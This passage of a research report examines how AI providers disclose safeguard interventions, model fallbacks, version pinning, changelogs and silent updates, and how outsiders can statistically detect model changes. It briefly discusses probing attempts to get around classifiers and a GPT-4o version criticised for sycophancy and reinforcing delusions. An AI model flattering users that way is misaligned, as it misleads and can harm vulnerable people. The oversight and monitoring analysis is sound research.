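Anthropic gave several reasons for restricting this work. In the system card, it said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It also noted that its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In its later statement to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it also cited national security, giving the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimize their own chips.

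Critics suspected a simpler, commercial motive. Anthropic sells access to AI models and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain if rivals got worse help. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that a lab worried about the pace of AI development should stop using its own best model for frontier research. He wrote that Anthropic was doing the opposite by keeping that use for itself and restricting everyone else's.

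Anthropic's later documents don't settle whether the commercial or the national security explanation is right. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes the restricted category as help with "competing AI models", which fits the commercial explanation. The help page for Fable models gives software for certain non-standard chips as an example, which fits the national security one. Both motives could be genuine. A company may also have a legitimate interest in not helping competitors copy its product, as thezvi argues.

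A commercial motive does not make a restriction wrong, but it makes secrecy harder to defend. Customers who know about a restriction can judge Anthropic's reasons, complain about mistakes or buy from another company. If the restriction is hidden, only Anthropic knows which answers it weakened, and it benefits from weakening them.

### Hiding how a safeguard works

A provider has a much better case for hiding how a safeguard works than for hiding that it acted. A bank that blocks a card payment doesn't explain its fraud rules, but it doesn't pretend the payment went through. Similarly, an AI provider can keep its classifiers' thresholds and training data secret while telling each user that a safeguard has intervened.

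When a classifier blocks a request through Anthropic's API, the response now names the general category, such as "frontier_llm". If another model then answers, the response names that model. Anthropic does not publish the full table of which model takes over from which. It also tries to discourage probing without hiding anything. For three categories, including frontier LLM development, it charges for refusals even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. People whose harmless requests trigger a safeguard by mistake also have to pay, though Anthropic limits the practice to categories where it finds few such mistakes.

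OpenAI also notifies API customers explicitly. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily cut off a customer's access to its most capable cybersecurity models if its monitoring detects enough suspicious activity, and the customer then receives an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI notes that Codex has different safeguards.

The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because every notice reveals a little about how the safeguard works, and this leaves some room for concealment in unusual circumstances. A provider investigating an account for a serious attack might reasonably keep quiet briefly, as long as it tells the customer afterwards if the suspicion proves false. But that would be a temporary measure against one suspect, whereas Fable 5's original safeguard was a standing policy, with no plan to tell users later that it had weakened their answers. The system card's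 general warning couldn't help a user decide which answers to distrust.

So none of the three cases gives a good reason to hide that a safeguard acted. Anthropic had a real argument about precision, but it used visible safeguards for more dangerous subjects, which undercut that argument. OpenAI could have labeled the rerouted answers in both of its cases without revealing what triggered the switch.

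### Has the visible design lasted?

Anthropic has kept the visible design in its later models, according to its published documents. The help page covers Fable 5, Fable 5.1 (released in September 2026) and the newer Fable 5.2. In the apps, all three show a notice when the model switches and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Requests about frontier LLM development now fall back to Claude Opus 5. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead.

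The restriction has spread to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for frontier LLM development, while Opus 5 does not, and promises that "All fallbacks are transparent". Willison had hoped that Anthropic would drop this category of refusals altogether, but the company has kept the refusals and stopped hiding them.

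Anthropic has made other safeguards more precise while keeping them visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that its cybersecurity safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, although they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The safeguard against distillation became stricter. At launch, Fable 5 passed suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic now completely blocks requests to extract the model's reasoning.

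The notice is less obvious for later messages in an API conversation that has already fallen back to a second model. Anthropic remembers the fallback for about an hour and may send these messages straight to the second model. The replies then lack the marker that shows a handover, because no model has declined those messages. They still include the name of the model that answered, so a developer who records it with every reply will notice the change, but one who looks only for the marker may miss it.

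All of this evidence comes from Anthropic. A hidden safeguard like the first one would show users no notice, label or unexpected model name, and they learned about that one only because Anthropic described it in the system card.

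## How far can users rely on version names and changelogs?

Anthropic kept Fable 5's name when it replaced the model's hidden safeguard, so a developer who requested claude-fable-5 before and after the switch could have had the same question handled differently. Requesting a specific version, or version pinning, is still the main protection providers offer against unannounced changes. It works well against new weights but poorly against most other changes.

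### What a pin does

Suppose the online shop had built its assistant on GPT-4o. It could have requested the model as gpt-4o, an alias that OpenAI points at one of several dated snapshots, or as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is one of those snapshots. If OpenAI repoints the alias, a shop that uses it gets the new version with its next request, without changing its own software. A shop that pinned the August snapshot keeps that version until the shop edits the name or OpenAI retires the snapshot.

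OpenAI said in 2023 that it offers pinned versions because performance may get worse on some tasks even though most measurements improve with a new model, according to a quote in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. OpenAI doesn't count such a loss as a breaking change. A copy of its documentation on Apidog lists differences in how snapshots respond to prompts among its "backwards-compatible" changes. OpenAI advises developers to pin a version and write their own tests.

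An alias doesn't always point to the newest version. OpenAI released another GPT-4o snapshot in November 2024, but in spring 2026 the alias gpt-4o still pointed to the August 2024 one. It can also be hard to find out when an alias moved. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked on OpenAI's forum when gpt-4o had begun to point to the August snapshot. A reply offered a list of aliases and their current snapshots but didn't say when the change had happened.

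In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on how well they disclose changes. All nine offer names with a date or version number, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin. Only two publish a central list of which model each alias points to. According to DeepSeek's release notes, the alias deepseek-chat pointed to a succession of models over nineteen months, with ten documented releases.

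### What stays fixed

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but warns on the same page that the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that picks each token can change. It tells developers that an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause if they notice an unexpected difference.

In 2025 Anthropic promised more than it does now. It wrote that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform, so that developers could "rely on stable performance across different environments". The current wording is more accurate, because infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025 degraded Claude's answers in the API, and pinning a snapshot did not protect developers from them.

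Pins don't protect a customer's own settings either. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the API version dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting. Even in earlier versions, models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any temperature except the default. A researcher who set the temperature to 0 in an old study can't repeat that study on a newer Claude model.

OpenAI also kept the names gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna when it repaired the image fault in September 2026. Customers were presumably glad of the repair. If each name had referred to a completely fixed model, customers who had pinned it would have kept the fault until they noticed and moved to another version.

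Companies that resell models add their own rules. Google's cloud platform offers aliases that always lead to the latest stable Gemini model. Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud choose a model version and, separately, an upgrade policy. Microsoft describes three policies in the documentation for its government cloud. Customers can have the deployment move to a new default version as soon as there is one, or only when the current version expires. They can also opt out of upgrades, but then their requests fail after the retirement date.

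An Azure customer can therefore select a dated version and still end up on a different one. Chalaba (2026) had deployed the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini with a policy of upgrading once a new default was available. In a March post on Microsoft's forum, *Azure Open AI model update*, Chalaba asked whether the model would change at retirement or before, and on what date. The retirement date Chalaba saw was 1 October 2026, whereas OpenAI's own API is due to keep the same snapshot until 14 January 2027.

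Abraham and Bucknall found similar gaps elsewhere. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its models 11 months before Bedrock did. By default, Azure also screens OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a request to the same snapshot can be refused on Azure and answered elsewhere.

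### Choosing a model in a chat app

People who use ChatGPT or a similar app usually can't pin a version. ChatGPT's menu offers names such as GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI updates the models behind these names without changing the names. Seven of the companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored run a chatbot as well as an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is using.

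The model a user selects isn't always the one that answers, either. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a user had selected a model that doesn't reason before answering, ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant. This would have included people who had chosen GPT-4o. Settings can also change while their labels stay the same. OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's Standard thinking time in January 2026 and again on 3 February, so somebody who chose Standard throughout got less reasoning each time. The company says it adjusts these defaults periodically.

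Ordinary users may be better off with fewer versions to choose from. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the existing menu a "very confusing mess". Most people would gain little from a list of dated snapshots. But researchers who study the app and people who depend on a particular model cannot opt out of updates.

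### What the system fingerprints showed

A developer may want to check whether a pinned model is staying the same. For some of its models, OpenAI attaches a short code called system_fingerprint to each response. According to OpenAI's documentation, the code identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and developers should treat a change in the code as a sign that the system has changed.

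Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt to six model names in batches of 100 requests, about two batches a day for each name. They kept the temperature at 0 and always used the same seed, a number that controls the random draws. All the requests came from one account at one internet address. Differences in the codes should therefore reflect something on OpenAI's side.

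| Name requested | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

A developer who followed OpenAI's advice would have had constant alarms. Even for the May 2024 snapshot, which had the fewest fingerprints, at least 81% of randomly chosen pairs of responses from the two months would have had different fingerprints. This is because the chance of a match can be no higher than the share of responses with the most common fingerprint.

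In this sample, a fingerprint could help confirm which snapshot was behind an alias. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared none with any other name. The alias gpt-4.1 had 67 fingerprints that never appeared under its snapshot, but this doesn't prove that it sometimes pointed to a different one, because with so many rare fingerprints, two samples from the same pool would also differ.

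Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the code represents. A new code could reflect different chips, a software update or a change to a filter, and many such differences might not affect the answers. The study therefore shows that a dated name covers many configurations, but not that the model's behaviour kept changing. An auditor who wants to cite an identifier like a program's hash can't use the codes, because a single snapshot produces dozens of them.

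Developers are also losing access to the fingerprints. OpenAI has marked the field that contains them as deprecated, meaning that it plans to remove the field, and its newer Responses API doesn't return them. GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through that API, so an agent built on the model gets no fingerprints.

### When a snapshot retires

A pin lasts only as long as the provider keeps the snapshot available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The Claude Opus 4.1 snapshot dated 5 August 2025 stopped working exactly a year later. Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that this forces people to leave models they value and disrupts research that compares models over time. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

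OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave six months for GPT-5. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that two GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down only three months later, on 14 January 2027. These models seem to fall under the six-month promise, and OpenAI's list gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice.

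| Where people use the model | Notice of retirement | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Six months promised for most models, three for specialized ones; sometimes two weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days promised | Requests fail |
| Azure (government cloud) | Emails and alerts | Requests fail or move to a newer version, depending on the customer's policy |
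| ChatGPT | 15 days for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5, 90 for o3 | With GPT-5.1, old conversations continued on newer models |

An automatic upgrade keeps the service running, so a customer who missed the email may not realize that a different model is now giving the answers. A failure is inconvenient, but the customer knows that the model has gone.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and replaced the old model menu with a router. Goldman reported that users lamented losing models that had served as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Altman promised them ample notice if the company decided to retire it, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

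On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model the previous summer partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. It also reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people.

How long people could keep using GPT-4o depended on how they accessed it. Business, enterprise and university customers could use it in Custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In the API, the alias chatgpt-4o-latest also ended in February, but the dated snapshots stayed available. A developer who had pinned the August 2024 version could keep it for 11 months longer than a subscriber who had picked "GPT-4o" from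 the menu. The two weren't necessarily using the same version, since OpenAI had updated the one in ChatGPT several times.

Some people supported retiring GPT-4o. A critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* argued that its training had made it prone to sycophancy and to reinforcing delusions. On this view, the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because it pleased people so well that they fought its retirement. Users' attachment to a model doesn't show that it is good for them, so the argument gives some support for retiring GPT-4o, but it doesn't justify doing so at two weeks' notice.

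### What pinning costs

Pinning a model version preserves its faults as well as its strengths. If researchers find a new jailbreak and the provider fixes it by training a new version, everyone who stays on the old snapshot remains exposed. The provider may be able to block the attack with a filter instead, which is a good reason to exclude filters from any promise to keep a snapshot unchanged. In other cases, the older version is better. Developers who pinned the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o probably avoided the flattering version released in April 2025.

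The second drawback of pinning comes when the pinned version is retired and the changes from several versions arrive at once. Suppose a provider releases five updates in a year, and each changes how the shop's assistant handles 20 of its 1,000 monthly requests. A shop that uses the alias gets these changes 20 at a time, perhaps without knowing, while a shop that pins a version gets none for a year and then up to 100 together. OpenAI recommends that GPT-4o users move to GPT-6 Luna, a reasoning model released two years after the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o.

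But the shop with the pin has one big advantage because it knows the date in advance. Until then, it can run both versions on the same requests and compare the answers, as OpenAI recommends. The employee who reviews refunds could learn where the new model makes mistakes before any customer sees them. This takes time and money, and a shop that skips it may be worse off than if it had never pinned, because the whole year's changes will reach its customers on one day.

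Some customers also lose work they can't easily redo. Many companies have fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own examples, and these custom versions retire with the original model. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform on 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o shuts down, so a company that loses a custom GPT-4o won't be able to train a replacement there. OpenAI invites customers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity for a retired model, which some developers may be able to get.

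### Running the weights yourself

A company can avoid retirement dates by downloading an open-weight model and running it on machines it controls. It can check the file's hash, keep a copy, and go back to it in five years. It also decides when to change the system prompt, the filters and the serving software. But it has to buy or rent the chips, fix security problems and notice when the model needs replacing, and it can only use models whose weights are available.

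A model that stays fixed may still behave differently than it did in the developer's safety tests. Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that almost every widely used language model is quantized, or compressed by storing its numbers at lower precision, after training. Developers usually test the full-precision model and assume the results also apply to the compressed one, but people rarely check. A company that downloads a compressed copy therefore has a model that won't change, but possibly nobody has tested that version for safety.

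Paying another company to host the weights brings back much of the uncertainty. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI stated the precision at which it runs each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4. Groq hosts the same model but doesn't disclose the format it uses.

Replicate offers the best arrangement Abraham and Bucknall found. It identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. They say an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the model is bit-for-bit identical. That seems too strong, because the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. But the hash prevents confusion over which version a report is about, and it shows that precise names are practical for a commercial service.

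### What changelogs record

Since pins leave so much free to change, users also depend on what providers publish. Eight of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study keep a public changelog. These changelogs are fairly thorough about new models and prices, but only three or four describe how an existing model's behaviour has changed (the count is four in the paper's text and three in its scores). Only two companies mark changes that affect safety. One person scored the companies, although a second checked the evidence, so a difference of one company shouldn't carry much weight.

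Companies can be precise when a change would break a customer's software. Google published a tool-by-tool comparison when it changed the commands available to its Antigravity agent. Anthropic describes the exact error a developer will get if a request alters an earlier message. By contrast, OpenAI recorded each time it pointed its alias chat-latest to a different model in 2026, but didn't mention any difference in the answers. Even the kind of model changed, from ChatGPT's Instant model in June to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers by August.

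Details missing from a changelog sometimes appear on another page. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI's developer changelog announced the chat-latest snapshot without further detail. A ChatGPT release note from the same day, which also covered the API, described GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as easier to read and less likely to be long or full of bullet points. A developer whose software depended on bullet points would have needed to read the release notes for ChatGPT, which they might not use.

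*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, published on the policy site OECD.AI, describes a larger analysis of changelogs. It draws on research by The Future Society, a nonprofit, and doesn't represent the OECD's own view. The researchers examined 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, published between October 2023 and January 2025. They judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, meaning harm on a large scale, and that only 4.8% focused on safety or security.

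The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers counted any update that added features, improved abilities or reached more people, including the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so they must have used another total, which the article doesn't give. The low share of safety updates is more interesting. Companies may seldom make such changes, or they may make them often without announcing them, and a study of changelogs can't distinguish between the two.

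Other documents cover some of what changelogs omit. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but the instructions it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came from separate code. Postmortems are the most informative because they identify which part changed and when. But companies write them only after failures they admit to, sometimes weeks after the failure began.

### Matching a safety report to the running model

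A system card is more detailed than a changelog, but readers need to know which version it describes. OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers could request gpt-5-2025-08-07. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the card doesn't specify which dated snapshot OpenAI tested, so an auditor can't tell whether the results apply to the one available through the API.

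Anthropic came closest to solving this problem. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name. But some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but those scores don't describe the model customers use.

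*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, examined the same question for 13 companies, seven that develop models and six that host them. It described a "chain of custody" from a safety evaluation to a live system, which requires the provider to name the exact version it evaluated, show through its API which version is answering, and explain which changes in behaviour would make it repeat the evaluation or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 met the full standard in its public documents.

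The researchers also ran four small tests to show why this matters. The first looked at replies that steer a user away from something dangerous without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. The second compared DeepSeek V3 across endpoints, the third compared languages within a single deployment, and the fourth repeated prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. They found that behaviour can vary in each of these ways. Not all of this variation is evidence of change, since a model can answer differently in French and English without an update. The researchers conclude that outsiders can't attribute the differences to a particular cause, because no public information links the live system to the version the company evaluated.

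Abraham and Bucknall applied an even stricter test, asking whether an outsider could verify that an API response came from the system in the safety report. No company passed. This was predictable, because the name in a response is only the provider's claim, and verifying it would take technical proof that providers don't yet offer to the public. Eight of the nine companies don't even name the snapshot they evaluated, which is more telling because doing so would take only one line of text.

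The nine companies' overall scores ranged from 8 points out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with an average of 16.4. Seven of them publish numerical results from safety testing, so a lack of testing doesn't explain the low scores. Abraham and Bucknall report that disclosure after deployment was also among the industry's weakest areas in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on a much wider range of disclosures.

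### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

After a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, OpenAI promised to announce its updates and describe their known limitations, a promise Willison (2025) welcomed. OpenAI's model release notes up to August 2026 show that it has mostly announced its updates but rarely described their limitations.

In early June 2025, OpenAI disclosed known limitations in its changelog. When it updated ChatGPT's voice mode on 7 June, it warned that the new version might vary unexpectedly in tone and pitch, and that the voice still occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. A user who had read the entry would have recognized these sounds as a known fault. Three days later, the entry for the new model o3-pro also had a section on limitations.

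Later entries were more like advertisements. From October 2025 to May 2026, six entries described changes to models that were already in ChatGPT, and none listed known limitations in the model's behaviour. The February 2026 entry on GPT-5.2 Instant, for instance, promised answers that were "more measured and grounded in tone" but didn't mention anything that might have got worse. The May 2026 entry did warn that canvas, a feature for editing text and code, would no longer work with GPT-5.5 Instant.

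OpenAI did announce small changes that it might not have announced before, such as a reduction in teaser phrases. But it announced some changes late, such as the January cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time. And when OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025, a month after making its promise, the release notes had no entry for that version's deployment, so their readers first learned of it from the entry on its withdrawal.

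## How can an outsider tell that a model has changed?

Release notes can omit a new version, as OpenAI's did with o4-mini, so a customer may have to test the model to find out about a change. Hosted models often answer the same request differently even when nothing has changed, so resending an old request and getting a different answer does not show that the model has changed.

A model's answers can differ from one day to the next even if the model hasn't changed. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, planned a study in which Qwen 3.7 Plus would rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem. They decided to go ahead only if at least 99% of its rankings were the same the next day. Only 78% were, so they stopped. When they repeated the same 100 requests several times within one day, two rounds typically agreed on only 80.5% of the rankings, so what looked like an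 overnight change in the model was ordinary noise. They later got similar results from a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, for which two rounds agreed on about 85% of rankings whether they were hours or a day apart.

An outsider has to compare many earlier answers with many current ones and ask whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. The tester declares a change when the p-value falls below a chosen significance level. At a level of 5%, an unchanged model will still cause a false alarm in one test out of 20. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size.

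### Rerunning a test set

The online shop could write a set of refund questions with known answers and put them to its assistant every month. Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% level, the shop needs about this many questions in each run:

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a fall from 94% to 90% takes about 720 questions per run, and detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,770. Smaller changes take more questions to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of questions.

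The formula assumes that each run uses new questions. Reusing the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because a hard question is hard both times. If an update turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, accuracy still falls by four points, but about 290 questions are enough. Randomness in the model's answers reduces this advantage. If chance alone flips another 4% of the answers in each direction, the shop needs about 680 questions.

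Running so many questions regularly costs money. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. But unlike the cheaper methods that researchers have developed since, a test set measures whether the assistant has become worse at the shop's own work.

### The trouble with testing every hour

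Frequent testing also creates false alarms. Someone who tests a model every hour at a 1% significance level runs 8,760 tests a year and can expect about 88 false alarms if the model never changes. Monitoring 189 endpoints this way would produce more than 16,000 a year.

A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. To get only one false alarm a year, the tester would need a level of about 0.011%. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 94% to 90% would then take about 2,000 questions every hour instead of 720.

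Another solution is to let evidence build up over several tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor that does this. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, and compares them with a baseline from the same endpoint. It then combines the results using e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 if nothing has changed.

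One standard way to convert a p-value into an e-value is 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, and a p-value of 0.5 becomes about 0.7. If the tests are independent, the tester can multiply their e-values. When the model has not changed, the chance that the product will ever reach 100 is at most 1%. With an alarm set at 100, one p-value of 0.01 would not trigger it, but three in a row would, because 5 × 5 × 5 is 125. The guarantee may be weaker in practice because Stability Monitor compares every new sample with the same baseline, and an unusual baseline could produce a run of low p-values even if the model has not changed.

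Leshin and colleagues tried the system on models they hosted themselves. It detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software, and quantization at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts open-weight models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, so the alarm was correct even though the cause was not a new model.

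### Comparing the text of the answers

A test that compares whole answers doesn't need an answer key. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies hosting Meta's Llama models were serving them as Meta had released them. The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should match a new answer about as well as it matches another old one.

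Suppose the shop's assistant used to reply "Your refund is approved" or "Your refund is pending", and now replies "Your request is approved" or "Your request was approved". Counting each word as one token, the two old replies match in three positions, and so do the two new ones. An old reply and a new one match in only two positions on average. The test adds the two averages within the groups and subtracts twice the average between them:

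$$3+3-2\times 2=2$$

The result would be around 0 if both groups came from the same model. To find out whether 2 is surprisingly large, the tester can use a permutation test, which pools the old and new replies, splits them at random into two groups, and repeats the calculation for many such splits. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a result at least as large as the real one. Four replies are far too few for this test to work, but the calculation is the same with hundreds.

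Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, ten times each, for a total of 250 answers. With that sample, their test had a median power of 77.4% against versions that they had quantized or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written). It was much worse at distinguishing full-precision weights from the common 16-bit version. It detected a model that they had fine-tuned briefly on computer code more than half the time, although none of the passages involved code. An update for one purpose can change answers on unrelated subjects, so an outsider can detect a change without knowing what the provider meant to alter.

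"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024. To be fair to the hosts, it flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. It flagged 11, including all four from Perplexity. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the test could not show why. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI, which co-author Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

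The same test also works for closed models, because it can compare an endpoint with its own earlier answers. But the tester has to collect those answers before the change, so a customer who starts saving them only after becoming suspicious has nothing to compare against.

### Tracking log probabilities

Log probabilities can reveal small changes that the answers alone would not show. In a method called log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues send the endpoint a single letter, "x", ask for one token in return, and record the log probabilities that come with it. Rounding makes the values vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages.

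In the shop's case, three requests before and three after an update might give these log probabilities for the assistant's first action:

| First action | Before | After | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | −0.44, −0.45, −0.46 | −0.49, −0.50, −0.51 | 0.05 |
| Escalate case | −1.59, −1.60, −1.61 | −1.44, −1.45, −1.46 | 0.15 |

The test statistic *S* is the average of these differences over all the tokens:

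$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|=\frac{0.05+0.15}{2}=0.10$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens, and *a̅ᵢ* and *b̅ᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* before and after. A permutation test then checks whether 0.10 is more than noise. There are 20 ways to divide six requests into two groups of three. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.10, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%, the lowest possible with three requests on each side. With ten on each side, there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as about 0.001%.

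In this example, the chance of escalating a case rose from 20.2% to 23.5%. Someone who saw only the chosen actions would need about 2,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the change.

Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with Model Equality Testing and with a test of 100 algebra questions. They made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. The score in the table is the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

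| Method | Score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is more convincing than the difference in accuracy. Log-probability tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions, because their margins of error overlap. It was much better, though, at detecting very small changes, such as a single step of fine-tuning or the removal of a thousandth of the weights. Model Equality Testing became reliable only when about half the weights were removed. The benchmark consists largely of very small changes, which favours sensitive methods, and it doesn't include quantization, which Model Equality Testing detected.

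The costs are for one sample per prompt each hour, at GPT-4.1's prices. Each test in the benchmark used ten samples from each version, so at that rate a monitor would take ten hours to collect a full set of new answers.

### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues used this method to monitor 189 endpoints for a combined 42.8 years and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Endpoints at Fireworks AI had the highest rate, at 2.2 per year. Three of the suspected changes were to closed models, including one to xAI's Grok 4 and one to the copy of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. The researchers found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

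The total slightly overstates the number of separate updates. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Another seems to have been a superficial change in how the host converted tokens to text, because the probabilities stayed the same.

But the researchers probably missed many smaller changes. To avoid false alarms, they compared each day's readings with the previous day's and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The update in the shop example had an *S* of only 0.10, so they would not have flagged it. The high threshold makes the 37 more credible, but it also made the field study much less sensitive than the benchmark scores suggest.

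### Did OpenAI's models stay the same?

Luck probably doesn't explain why the researchers found no changes at OpenAI. If its endpoints had changed at the average rate, about six changes would have been expected in 6.9 years of combined monitoring, and the chance of finding none would have been well under 1%. Yet Ristea and Mavroudis later found dozens of system fingerprints under each dated OpenAI snapshot they tested.

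These findings are compatible, because a new fingerprint doesn't always mean new behaviour. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says only that developers "may see different outputs" when the fingerprint changes.

Zhu and Zhang tested whether the fingerprint code predicts behaviour. They saw 19 different fingerprints from one GPT-4.1 snapshot in a single day. Two answers to the same request agreed 85.4% of the time when their fingerprints matched and 88.4% of the time when the fingerprints differed, so the fingerprint did not help predict whether an answer would change. If each fingerprint identified a distinct version of the model, answers with matching fingerprints should have agreed more often. DeepSeek's endpoint returned the same fingerprint throughout, but its rankings still differed about 12% of the time.

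According to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, the company may update the numerical configuration of its infrastructure "a few times a year". Seeing 19 codes in one day therefore suggests that OpenAI spreads requests over many servers with different configurations, not that it updated the model 19 times. If the mix of servers stays about the same, the daily average log probability will too, so a monitor that compares daily averages won't raise an alarm.

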